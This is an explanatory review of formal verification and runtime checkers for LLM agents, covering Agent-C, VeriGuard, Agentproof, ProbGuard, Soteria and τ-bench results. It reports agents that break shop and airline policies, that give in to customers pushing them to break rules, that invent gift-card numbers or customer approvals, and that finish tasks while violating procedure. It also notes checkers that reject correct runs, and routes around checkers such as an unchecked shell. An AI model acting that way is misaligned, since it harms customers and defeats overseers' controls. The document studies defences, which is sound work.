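Part of the variation is deliberate. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random. If "Reserve" has a probability of 0.9 and "Back" 0.1, the software picks "Back" in about one run in ten. Developers can lower the temperature, a setting that controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, so the same input should give the same output.

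In practice, a language model often gives different outputs for the same input, because computers round numbers as they add them. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, gives an example. The sum (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding loses the 0.1 next to such a large number, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A language model adds a huge number of values, and adding them in a different order can slightly change the probabilities of the next token. If two tokens are nearly tied, this may change which one ranks first, and everything the model writes afterwards may differ.

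The order of addition changes mainly because servers process requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software splits up its sums. Willison (2025) quotes Thinking Machines, which identified varying load, and so varying batch size, as the main reason that hosted models give different answers to the same prompt. An agent's choice of action can therefore depend on how busy the service is. Thinking Machines also released code meant to make the results independent of batch size.

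Even a deterministic model can act differently from one run to the next because its inputs differ. Web pages change, and customers phrase their answers in new ways.

### Why nobody proves the model safe

Removing the randomness would not make a large model's behavior provable. The same input would always give the same output, but a proof has to cover every input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. A proof can cover them without testing each one, but it has to account for billions of numerical weights that nobody designed by hand. Existing methods for neural networks calculate bounds on how much each layer's output can change when the input changes. These bounds tend to get looser with every layer, so the methods work best on small networks and narrow properties, such as whether a tiny change to an image can alter its label.

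A claim such as "the model never pays the wrong person" is also too imprecise to prove. It refers to people and payments, while the model produces tokens. To make it precise, someone would have to define "the wrong person" for every conversation the model might have.

### A proof that holds for any model

A checker is much smaller than a model, and a proof about the checker need not involve the model. Let *s* be the interface state just before an action *a* would run. For rules about the order of actions, *s* also includes the record of earlier actions. Let φ(*s*, *a*) mean that *a* satisfies the specification in *s*. The proof needs two premises.

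1. If the checker allows *a* in state *s*, then φ(*s*, *a*) is true.
2. If an action *a* runs in state *s*, then the checker allowed *a* in state *s*.

If an action ran, then by the second premise the checker allowed it in the state in which it ran. By the first premise, the action satisfied φ in that state. Therefore, every action that ran satisfied φ.

The model's probability distribution π appears in neither premise, so the conclusion would still hold if an operator raised the temperature, switched to a weaker model or replaced the model with a program that outputs random characters. The checker would block nearly everything the random program proposed, so the program would get nothing done, but no action that ran would violate φ.

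The argument also extends to conditions that must hold throughout a task, such as an account balance never falling below zero. Suppose the balance starts at or above zero, and φ allows a payment only if it would not make the balance negative. Then, by induction, the balance never falls below zero, however many payments the agent makes. The checker must be able to predict each payment's effect, and the proof fails if anything else, such as a standing order, can take money out of the account.

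In a real system, the two premises depend on several things.

1. **The checker's code is correct.** A bug can make it allow an action that violates φ.
2. **There is no way around it.** An agent with a checked payment tool and an unchecked shell could write a script that contacts the bank directly.
3. **The state doesn't change between the check and the action.** Chen and Wang's trading signal, which reversed while an order was on its way, breaks this assumption.
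4. **The software runs exactly what the checker read.** An extra layer of shell quoting can turn a checked command into a different one.

The proof doesn't require φ to express what the user wants, and a mistranslated rule gives a valid guarantee of the wrong thing.

Even an accurate rule can allow a hallucinated action. Suppose a payment app's φ requires that the payee is one of the user's contacts, that the amount is at most $100 and that the user has unlocked the app. The user writes, "Send Sam $40 for the tickets." Sam Lee bought the tickets, but the agent confuses him with Sam Patel and proposes to pay Patel. Patel is a contact, $40 is under the limit and the app is unlocked, so the payment satisfies φ. The checker allows it, and the wrong person gets the money.

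The same checker would have stopped a payment to an invented contact or one for $400. A stricter rule could require the payee to be Sam Lee, but then something has to work out that "Sam" means Sam Lee. If the agent's model does that, it may write the wrong name into the rule. The app could also ask the user, "Pay Sam Patel $40?", because the user knows which Sam they meant.

### Agent-C and the order of tool calls

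In one test, a customer asked a shop's agent to return a digital camera and gave an order number. The shop's policy required the agent to confirm the customer's identity before doing anything else. The agent looked up the order and gave out its details without confirming this, even though a guard model called DynaGuard was checking its actions against the policy. The lookup would have been allowed if the agent had confirmed the customer's identity first.

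*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a checker for such rules. A developer writes the policy in a small formal language with words such as "before", "after" and "for all". Under the rule for Sofia's request, the agent can call `get_order_details` only if an earlier call to `find_user_id_by_email` succeeded, the order exists and the user found by that earlier call owns it.

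Agent-C applies the rule while the model is generating the call.

1. The model writes the name of a tool and then its arguments. The software checks that each argument has the right type.
2. Agent-C reads the relevant facts from the shop's database, such as who owns the order.
3. It adds the proposed call to the trace, the record of all calls so far, and translates the trace and the rules into one logical formula.
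4. A solver, a program that determines whether a formula can be true, tests it. If it can be true, the call runs.
5. Otherwise Agent-C discards the call and the model tries again. When the attempts run out, the model gets an error message instead.

The formula for Sofia's order can't be true, because the missing identity check should already have happened. But if a policy says that every opened file must later be closed, the formula for opening a file can still be true, since the agent may close the file afterwards. Agent-C therefore lets the agent open the file, but doesn't record the session as safely finished until the agent has closed the file. If the agent gives up early and leaves the file open, the session ends in an error state.

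Kamath and colleagues prove that if the trace satisfies the rules, it still satisfies them after any call that Agent-C returns. The proof follows the program line by line and shows that the program releases a tool call only after the solver has accepted the formula. This applies the argument of the two premises to a particular piece of software. The proof also relies on a version of the third assumption above, that no other process changes the tools' data. A shop where staff edit orders while the agent is working would have to lock the record first.

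With open-weight models, Agent-C can go back to the last valid part of a call and regenerate only what follows. Commercial providers don't give access to the probabilities this requires, so Agent-C has their models generate a whole new call. On retail tasks, Qwen3-8B generated an average of 359 tokens per invocation when it regenerated only part of a call and 600 when it regenerated the whole call. It also completed more tasks with partial regeneration.

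The tests used τ-bench, in which one language model plays a customer and another acts as a service agent for a shop or an airline. Conformance is the share of tasks in which the agent never broke the policy. A task counts as a success only if the agent completed it and followed the policy throughout.

| Model | Setting | Conformance without Agent-C | With Agent-C | Success without Agent-C | With Agent-C |
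|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Shop | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Shop | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | Shop | 37.7% | 100% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | Airline | 35.3% | 100% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

Across all 199 tasks, GPT-5's conformance rose from 83.7 to 100 per cent. In 34 of these tasks, the customer tries to make the agent break the rules. In the 17 such tasks set in the shop, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without Agent-C did what the customer wanted 29 per cent of the time. In one, it tried to send a refund to a PayPal account although the customer had paid by card. With Agent-C, none of these attempts succeeded for any model.

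Kamath and colleagues report that GPT-5's overall task success rose from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent. But the separate results for ordinary tasks average 61.0 and 64.3 per cent when weighted by the number of tasks, so the gain may be closer to 3 points than 4.5. Some of the gain may come from the scoring, because a task that the agent used to complete while breaking a rule now counts as a success if the agent completes it without breaking one.

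GPT-5 broke no rule in any of the airline tasks but still failed 57 per cent of them. A proof that an agent followed the policy therefore does not guarantee that it completed the task correctly. The agent may still have booked the wrong flight, missed a change or made no booking at all.

Invented facts can also satisfy some of the rules. The shop's policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card, but the formal rule accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card". An agent that made up a gift card number would satisfy that condition, and only another rule or the refund tool could stop it. Kamath and colleagues also gave the agent a tool that records the customer's approval of an action. If the agent wrongly infers that the customer has agreed and calls this tool, the trace contains an approval and the next step satisfies the rule requiring it.

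The checking took time as well. With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took 480 seconds on average with Agent-C and 333 without it.

### VeriGuard's proved policy code

Since the guarantee depends on the checker's code, it makes sense to prove that code correct. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, have a language model write the checker as a Python function, along with a contract that says what the function must do. The notation for such a contract is

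{P} *p* {Q},

which means that if the condition P holds before the program *p* runs, then Q holds when it finishes. For an agent that may email only colleagues, Q might be "if the function returns allow, every recipient's address belongs to the company". After some automatic tests, a verification program called Nagini tries to prove the contract. When the proof fails, the model gets the error and revises its work, up to a fixed number of times. All this happens once, before the agent starts.

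At run time, a second language model reads the agent's text and fills in the proved function's inputs, such as the list of recipients. No proof covers this step. In an example from VeriGuard's own prompt, the text is a request to email alex@example.com and "Dona Jhonson", with no address for the second person. The extracted list nevertheless contains dona@example.com. If the policy allows only addresses at example.com, the function will correctly approve this list, even if Dona's real address is different.

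Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard on a benchmark of attacks against agents. Without a defence, 50 to 64 per cent of the attacks succeeded on average, depending on the model, and with VeriGuard none did. A simpler guard, which just had a language model check whether the agent was following the policy, also stopped every attack. But the agent completed more of its ordinary tasks with VeriGuard. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it completed 63.3 per cent, compared with 40.2 per cent under the simpler guard.

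The proof probably contributed little to these scores. Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's components one at a time, and the attacks stopped succeeding before formal verification was added. A proof is most valuable for rare inputs that neither the tests nor the benchmark include, so a benchmark score can't measure its main benefit.

### Agentproof and workflows drawn in advance

Agent-C and VeriGuard check each action when the agent proposes it. Before an agent starts, *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) checks every route the agent could take. This works for agents built with software such as LangGraph, where the developer defines the task as a graph. Each node is a step, such as a model call, a tool or a human approval, and each edge is a permitted move from one step to the next.

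In one example, an agent sorts incoming emails into urgent and normal, drafts a reply and sends it. The developer has forgotten to connect the drafting step for normal emails to the sending step, so those replies are never sent. Agentproof finds the dead end by searching the graph and prints the path that leads to it. To check that no refund can happen without human approval, it removes every approval node and searches again from the start node. If the search can still reach the refund tool, some path avoids approval.

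The result holds whatever the model writes at each node, because the model can only choose among the edges the developer drew. For rules about order, Agentproof turns each rule into a small state machine that tracks how much of the rule the agent has satisfied, then searches all combinations of graph node and machine state. For a 12-node graph and a two-state machine, there are at most 24 combinations. The structural checks took about a tenth of a second on a graph with 5,000 nodes.

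The agents in most of the experiments described so far have no such graph, because they may call any tool at any step. Drawn as a graph, such an agent is a single model node with an edge to every tool and an edge back from each. That graph allows tool calls in any sequence, so the search would report that the agent can look up an order before confirming the customer's identity, even if it never does. If the software adds a tool or another agent during the run, the graph that Agentproof checked is out of date, and the developer has to check the new one. Dantas and colleagues found the same restriction in most of the 15 studies in their survey that check before execution. Systems that checked complete plans had handled only 5 to 30 actions.

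Agentproof can misread a workflow graph even when the graph is fixed. In LangGraph workflows, it identifies a human approval by checking for the word "human" in the step's name. It therefore classifies a step called "manager_approval" as a model call and raises a false alarm. More seriously, a model step called "humanize_reply" could pass as an approval.

Xavier and colleagues wrote 18 small workflows, some with known mistakes, and tested them. Five had structural defects such as dead ends, and ten had no human approval step. The checks can therefore find such defects, but the test didn't measure how common the defects are in real products.

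### ProbGuard's forecast from past runs

A series of individually acceptable steps can lead to danger. For example, a household robot might turn on the stove, go to fetch a parcel and get another request at the door. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) applies a rule for this case that the agent must not be out of the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. A checker that acts only when the ten minutes are up can prevent little of the danger, so ProbGuard uses records of earlier runs to estimate in advance how likely the agent is to break the rule.

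ProbGuard first reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state. ProbGuard then builds a discrete-time Markov chain, which consists of a finite set of states *S* and, for every pair of states, a probability P(*s*′ | *s*) that the agent moves next from *s* to *s*′. For each *s*, these probabilities add up to 1. They depend only on the current state, not on how the agent reached it.

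The probabilities come from counting. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the agent moves from "stove off, in the kitchen" to "stove on" with probability 31/184, or 16.8 per cent.

Here is a smaller chain with invented numbers, based on 88 recorded runs that all begin with the stove on and the agent in the kitchen.

| Present state | Next state | Times seen | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stove on, agent in kitchen | Stove off, task finished | 80 | 0.8 |
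| Stove on, agent in kitchen | Stove on, agent away | 20 | 0.2 |
| Stove on, agent away | Stove on, agent in kitchen | 12 | 0.6 |
| Stove on, agent away | Away too long (unsafe) | 8 | 0.4 |

Let *x* be the chance of an unsafe outcome when the agent is in the kitchen and *y* the chance when it is away. An agent in the kitchen can reach an unsafe outcome only by leaving, so *x* = 0.2*y*. An agent outside either returns to the kitchen or stays away too long, so *y* = 0.6*x* + 0.4. Solving these equations gives *x* = 1/11, about 9 per cent, and *y* = 5/11, about 45 per cent. The value of *x* matches the records, in which 8 of the 88 runs ended unsafely.

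ProbGuard intervenes when the agent's chance of staying safe falls below a threshold θ. If θ is 90 per cent, ProbGuard does nothing while the agent is in the kitchen, where the chance is 91 per cent, but intervenes as soon as the agent leaves and the chance drops to 55 per cent. It can stop the agent, or it can add a warning to the agent's prompt and let the agent decide again, though the agent can ignore the warning.

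### How many past runs are enough

An estimate based on few runs may be far off. Wang and colleagues use a type of guarantee called "probably approximately correct". If *p* is the true chance of staying safe and p̂ the estimate, the guarantee is

Pr(|p̂ − *p*| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that the recorded runs give an estimate within ten percentage points of the truth. For a single proportion measured on independent runs, a standard bound says that

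*n* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

runs are enough, which works out at 185. A chain has many proportions to estimate, and small errors in them can combine into a large one. Depending on the scenario and the type of guarantee, Wang and colleagues calculate that they would need between 185 and about 100,000 runs.

Wang and colleagues used 30 runs for each task or scenario. The simple bound then gives a margin of about 25 percentage points, so the true chance could be as low as 66 per cent when the estimate is 91 per cent. They say that they were testing whether the monitor is useful with little data and that its estimates are not certified.

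ProbGuard's main assumption is that future runs will resemble the recorded ones, and more data would not remove it. ProbGuard collects its records before deployment and doesn't update them. If the operator installs a new model or the robot moves to another home, the old counts may no longer apply. The bound measures how well the recorded runs represent the process that produced them, so it can't cover a change in that process.

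The risk estimate also depends on how the states are defined. Suppose one agent leaves the kitchen knowing that the stove is on, while another leaves because it hallucinates that it has turned the stove off. ProbGuard's chain does not record this false belief, so both agents are in the state "stove on, agent away" and get the same risk, even though the second has no reason to go back.

### ProbGuard's results

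The household tests used an agent running GPT-4o-mini.

| Response to a warning | Threshold θ | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Add a warning to the prompt | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

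Stopping the agent at the strictest threshold prevented nearly all unsafe outcomes, but it also prevented most of the useful work. The added warning seems a better compromise, since it left about a third of the original unsafe outcomes and preserved about four fifths of the completed tasks. Dantas and colleagues report a completion rate of 80.4 per cent for this setting, but that is the share of the unmonitored agent's completions that remained (47.7 out of 59.4).

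Wang and colleagues also tested ProbGuard on a driving simulator whose control software contains no language model. It predicted every violation in seven scenarios. With a threshold of 0.7, its longest warning came 38.66 seconds before the violation, but it also raised an alarm on every safe run, so its alarms did not distinguish unsafe runs from safe ones. With a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms, and its warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violation, the shortest of which would be too late for a driver to act on.

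### How small misses add up

Suppose 2 per cent of an agent's proposed actions are hallucinated and the checker misses 10 per cent of those. Then 0.2 per cent of all proposed actions are hallucinated ones that get through. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through in *n* steps is

1 − (1 − 0.02 × 0.10)ⁿ,

which for 100 steps is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or 18 per cent.

| Steps | No checker | 10% missed | 1% missed |
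|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 87% | 18% | 2% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 86% | 18% |

A task that is ten times as long needs a checker that misses a tenth as much to stay equally safe.

Real errors are rarely independent. An agent that misreads an account number in step 5 may reuse the wrong number in steps 6 and 7, and a checker that accepted it once will probably accept it again. For the same overall error rate, this clustering means that fewer runs go wrong but those that do contain more errors. If the chance of a miss is 0.2 per cent per step, the chance of at least one miss in 100 steps can't exceed 20 per cent, however the errors depend on each other, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances.

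A sound checker catches every violation of φ, so the risk of missing one stays at zero however many steps the agent takes. Errors that φ doesn't cover still accumulate as if there were no checker. If φ covers half of the agent's hallucinated actions, the other half amount to 1 per cent of all steps, and the chance of at least one in 100 steps is 63 per cent. With the imperfect checker, which had 90 per cent recall, the chance of missing at least one hallucinated action was 18 per cent. For an agent that mostly picks the wrong Sam, a fallible check against the conversation may prevent more harm than a proof about the contact list. Operators can use both, and if an action needs approval from each, the second check can't weaken the guarantee of the first.

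### The dispute over proof-based safety

The wrong payment to Sam Patel is a small example of a wider disagreement about whether AI systems need guarantees. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that AI systems in critical uses should come with quantitative guarantees rather than rely on tests, because tests cover only the situations somebody tried and a capable system will meet others. The paper proposes three components: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a specification of which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a proof or a probability bound that others can inspect.

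Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, replies that proofs are about symbols, while the dangers people worry about are in the physical world. There is no complete set of rules for biology or human behaviour from which a proof could start, and even if there were, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to apply them. A proof about a poor model of the world may therefore be valid but tell us very little.

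Dalrymple and colleagues accept that any guarantee is relative to the world model. They regard this as an advantage, because an explicit model can be examined and improved, and can use probabilities to represent uncertainty. The main open question is whether anyone can write a model good enough for the harms that matter.

For software agents, the answer depends on the rule. Whether Sofia Li owns an order is a fact in the shop's database, which the refund tool will also use. In this case the model and the world are almost the same thing, so Dickson's objection has little force. Which Sam bought the tickets is a fact about two people, and the app may hold no record of it. The stove is an intermediate case, since the robot's sensors report whether it is on but may be wrong. Kamath and colleagues' theorem concerns the first kind of rule and should not be treated as evidence that similar proofs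 are possible for the others.

### How strong the evidence is

In their 2026 review of 38 studies, Dantas and colleagues graded the evidence behind nine of the field's main claims. They used GRADE, a system from medicine that rates evidence as High, Moderate, Low or Very Low. Each claim starts at High and drops a level for each weakness, such as a narrow test domain, conflicting results or support from only one study. "Very Low" means the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one.

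Seven of the nine claims were rated Very Low and two Moderate. The Very Low claims include Agentproof's fast detection of defects, ProbGuard's early warnings, and 100 per cent conformance through runtime enforcement, which rests on Agent-C and one other system. The Moderate claims are that none of 16 agents scored above 60 per cent on a safety benchmark with 2,000 test cases, and that language models write grammatically valid temporal logic more than 90 per cent of the time, though a valid formula isn't necessarily right.

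The grades warrant some caution. One person selected the studies. When three of the review's authors later repeated the search and screened 37 records, they agreed well with each other but found 11 relevant studies that the review had missed and unanimously rejected three that it had included. Dantas and colleagues also started every claim at High, although GRADE's guidelines start observational studies at Low, so a stricter reader would lower both Moderate claims to Low.

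GRADE was designed to assess measurements, not proofs. If the proof about Agent-C is correct and its assumptions hold, more experiments would not make its conclusion any truer. The low grade applies to the experimental evidence on how often agents break rules without a checker, how many tasks they finish with one, and whether either figure would be similar outside a simulated shop and airline.

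## Retail and airline agents after an action is blocked

Blocking a wrong action prevents harm, but the customer still needs the refund or the new flight. *The Verifier Tax*, published in March 2026, measured how often agents finish such tasks within the rules when a checker stops their forbidden actions. It used 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, the simulated shop and airline on which Kamath and colleagues also tested Agent-C. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, plays the customer, who has a goal such as changing a delivery address. A task counts as completed if the company's database ends in the correct state.

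The study compared three agent designs.

1. **Tool-Calling.** One model chooses actions, and the software runs them immediately.
2. **Triad.** The same model plays three roles: a planner proposes the next step, an actor turns it into a tool call or a reply, and a verifier accepts or rejects the result using general rules of thumb.
3. **Triad-Safety.** This is the Triad design with the company's rules added to the verifier's prompt.

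After a rejection, the actor gets the reason and tries again. If the verifier rejects three attempts in a row, the system executes the third anyway, which happened in 28 of 1,980 runs. The experiments used two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, with three runs of every task for each combination of model and design.

### Safe and unsafe success

Let Rᵢ be 1 if run *i* completes its task and 0 otherwise, and let Vᵢ be 1 if the run contains at least one violation of the rules. Over *n* runs, the safe success rate is

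SSR = (1/*n*) · Σᵢ Rᵢ(1 − Vᵢ).

The unsafe success rate is the overall success rate minus this figure. A violation could be changing the database before the identity check, making an irreversible change without the customer's explicit consent, or using an invented value.

| Model | Setting | Design | Overall success | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Airline | Tool-Calling | 22.7% | 0.0% | 22.7% |
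| GPT-OSS-20B | Airline | Triad-Safety | 23.3% | 0.0% | 23.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Retail | Tool-Calling | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Retail | Triad-Safety | 21.5% | 0.6% | 20.9% |
| GLM-4-9B | Airline | Tool-Calling | 28.7% | 0.7% | 28.0% |
| GLM-4-9B | Airline | Triad-Safety | 25.3% | 4.7% | 20.7% |
| GLM-4-9B | Retail | Tool-Calling | 4.9% | 2.6% | 2.3% |
| GLM-4-9B | Retail | Triad-Safety | 5.5% | 2.9% | 2.6% |

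Safe success stayed below 5 per cent in eleven of the twelve combinations of model, setting and design, and was 5.3 per cent in the other, GLM-4-9B with the plain Triad design in the airline setting. Yet with GPT-OSS-20B in retail, the verifier intercepted 94.1 per cent of the non-compliant actions the agent proposed.

### How both percentages can be true

The 94 per cent is a share of proposed actions, while the safe success rate is a share of tasks. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and proposes one forbidden action in each. The verifier blocks 94 of these actions, and the agent then finds a permitted way to finish only 4 of those 94 tasks. The other 6 forbidden actions run, and 5 of those tasks end with the database in the correct state. The verifier has blocked 94 per cent of the forbidden actions, but overall success is 9 per cent and safe success is 4 per cent.

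Failed recoveries can't fully explain the study's results, because agents without a verifier also had almost no safe successes. In retail, the main cause was the third kind of violation, identifiers without a proper source. An audit script flagged these in 93.7 per cent of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs, so at most 6.3 per cent of those runs could be safe successes.

The verifier can't have caught most of these identifiers. If one got through in each flagged run, a verifier with a 94 per cent interception rate would have rejected over 4,000 actions in a single retail condition, but all the verifiers in the study together rejected about 2,500. The 94 per cent rate therefore seems to cover only the violations that the verifier checked for.

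The audit may also have been too strict. It counts identifiers "not grounded in retrieved environment state", which, read literally, includes an order number that the customer typed correctly. The airline figures for GPT-OSS-20B are also odd, because they imply that nearly every run that broke a rule still completed its task. At most 26.4 per cent of the runs contained a violation and 23.6 per cent were unsafe successes, so at most 2.8 per cent of the runs can have both broken a rule and failed.

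### Recovery and its cost

*The Verifier Tax* measures recovery as the share of runs with at least one intervention that go on to succeed, safely or not. With GPT-OSS-20B and the Triad-Safety design, recovery was about 21 per cent on airline tasks and near zero on retail tasks. The retail figure is based on only three safety rejections, none of which led to a success. For a larger group of policy rejections in retail, recovery was 17.4 per cent.

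These rates look less alarming when compared with the agents' usual performance. Across both designs with a verifier, 21.3 per cent of runs with no rejection or tool error succeeded, compared with 18.7 per cent of runs with only a rejection and 7.7 per cent of runs with both. Since runs with only a rejection succeeded almost as often as runs with neither, the agents' main problem was that they failed most tasks anyway.

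The verifier designs made 1.6 to 2.2 times as many model calls as the baseline and used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. By a rough count, retries after rejections account for a fifth of the extra calls. Most of the rest come from running a planner and a verifier on every turn. Retries don't use up conversation turns, but agents with a verifier progressed more slowly at first. After five turns, GPT-OSS-20B had completed 9.3 per cent of airline tasks with Triad-Safety and 16.0 per cent without a verifier. By turn 15, the two rates were nearly equal.

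Checkers also withhold correct work. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026), a model reviewed finished runs before releasing the result. It rejected 61 per cent of the invalid runs in both the retail and airline settings, but also 17 per cent of the correct retail runs and 41 per cent of the correct airline runs. The 41 per cent figure is based on only 17 correct runs.

### Tracing an argument to its source

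Suppose a shop requires a customer number before the agent may change an order. A checker can confirm that the agent's tool call contains a real customer's number, but this doesn't show that the person in the conversation supplied it. If the agent filled in the number itself, it may be working on a stranger's account.

*The Verifier Tax* proposes a check that accepts an identifier only if it appears earlier in the session record, but does not test it. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) calls such records of where a tool's arguments came from "provenance". *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) describes a procedure for going through the possible sources of an argument in order.

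1. If the value exactly matches something the user wrote or a trusted constant, that is its source.
2. If it exactly matches a field in an earlier tool result, that field is its source.
3. If it is clearly a transformation of known values, it inherits all their sources.
4. If the source is still unclear and the value carries authority, such as the target of a change, the checker treats it as untrusted.
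5. For other values, a language model suggests a source, and the checker assumes the worst if the model is unsure.

Suppose a customer buys two items for $80, keeps the $20 one, and returns the other. The agent proposes a refund to a gift card.

| Argument | Source | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Order number | The customer's message | Accepted |
| Amount, $60 | The order record, $80 − $20 | Accepted |
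| Gift card number | None | Blocked |

The third step matters because many correct arguments don't appear word for word in the record. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, accepts both simple arithmetic on known values and entitlements that follow from a customer's status. A checker that required exact matches would block the $60 refund.

The checker has to trace the arguments of reads as well as writes, because a lookup can decide whose account the agent opens. If the agent invented the name it searched for, a customer number from a genuine database record is little evidence that the agent has the right customer. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that on τ-bench each additional deviation in a write cut the odds of success by up to 92 per cent in the airline tasks and 96 per cent in the retail tasks, while deviations in reads had little or no effect. A 92 per cent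 cut in the odds would turn an 80 per cent chance of success into about 24 per cent. These figures measure task success, not safety, so they don't show that reads can go unchecked.

An agent can change the wrong customer's account even when every value it uses can be traced to a source. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) added a second customer to τ-bench tasks. The lookup tool returned only one record, so the agents had no sign that another customer existed, and both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 sol wrote to the wrong account. The customer number they used had a real source, so tracing it would not have caught the error. Preventing it would require a lookup that reports every match, or a further question to the customer. Tracing would also miss the cancelled keyboard order, because that order number came from the customer's own records.

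When Dantas and colleagues compared seven enforcement and verification systems, only Agent-C even partly addressed whether an agent's credentials were genuine. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, have since included rules about sources in a working system. Their rule for refunds is

∀*c*: Refund. ∃*c*′: Lookup. *c*′.result ⇝ *c*.amount ∧ *c*.reservation = *c*′.reservation.

In words, every refund must take its amount from the result of a reservation lookup, and both calls must concern the same reservation. The arrow ⇝ means that data flows from one call into the other. He and colleagues tested these rules together with all their others, so the results don't show how much tracing contributes by itself.

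### Results with stronger models

*Soteria* also gives a blocked agent a plan to return to. Before the agent acts, a model writes a plan with branches for the different results the tools might return. The verification program Dafny then tries to prove that every path through the plan follows the rules. If a cancellation plan doesn't check whether the customer has already flown, the proof fails and the model revises the plan. During the run, a monitor checks each call, and if it blocks one, the agent sees which steps of the plan remain.

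He and colleagues compared this system with three checkers that inspect actions but provide no verified plan. The table shows safe success on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench.

| Model | Setting | No checker | Three other checkers | Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | Airline | 34.0% | 40.0–50.0% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Retail | 20.2% | 15.8–19.3% | 35.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Airline | 28.0% | 26.0–36.0% | 62.0% |
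| Gemini 3 Flash | Retail | 34.2% | 28.1–38.6% | 45.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Airline | 30.0% | 22.0–26.0% | 70.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Retail | 31.6% | 23.7–29.8% | 56.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Airline | 52.0% | 50.0–56.0% | 88.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Retail | 46.5% | 29.8–38.6% | 90.4% |

The figure of under 5 per cent doesn't apply to these models, which reached 20 to 52 per cent without any checker. Unsafe success still occurs. Opus 4.6 completed 64 per cent of the airline tasks, but only 52 per cent within the rules. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) also found that GPT-5 and Kimi-K2-Thinking completed some τ-bench tasks while breaking procedure.

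The results also support part of the original finding about blocking. In the retail tasks, eleven of the twelve pairings of a model with one of the other checkers had lower safe success than the model alone, as did five of twelve in the airline tasks. Each task ran only once, so small differences mean little, but a block without a plan doesn't guarantee a safe completion. With plans already in place, adding the monitor raised safe success in the airline tasks from 50 to 60 per cent for GPT-5.4-mini and from 38 to 62 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash.

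He et al. wrote the rules that their system enforces and corrected some of them while auditing the results, so the absence of violations largely follows from the setup. The system also costs more to run because it writes a new plan after each customer message. The cost of an airline task with Opus 4.6 rose from 32 to 80 cents.

A clear error message may be enough to keep blocked actions from reducing the number of tasks an agent completes. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) put the airline's rules into the tools, which refuse a forbidden call and state the rule it broke. These checks cut the share of tasks in which GPT-5 broke an enforceable rule from 20 per cent to zero. Its success rate rose from 68 to 70 per cent and GPT-4o's from 36 to 48 per cent, but neither gain was statistically significant on 50 tasks. One of the checks confirms who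 owns a ticket by requiring the agent to supply a user number, so its reliability still depends on where the agent got that number.

*LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) compared refusals with and without an explanation, using five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. The models completed 72.7 per cent of τ²-bench tasks without a checker, 68.9 per cent when the checker refused actions without explanation, and 70.9 per cent when it named the broken rule and gave a hint. Explanations also raised the share of refused actions that the agent later carried out properly, from 5.5 to 9.1 per cent. These low rates don't only reflect failures, because some refused actions, such as cancelling a non-refundable ticket, should never be carried out.

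Small models don't always do as badly as the two in *The Verifier Tax*. Without a checker, the Qwen models made changes that the formal rules forbid in only 28 of 1,390 runs. The results are only roughly comparable, because those rules cover less than the earlier audit and the tasks include some for a telecoms company. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* page lists known problems with the grading or wording of 24 of the older benchmark's 50 airline tasks.

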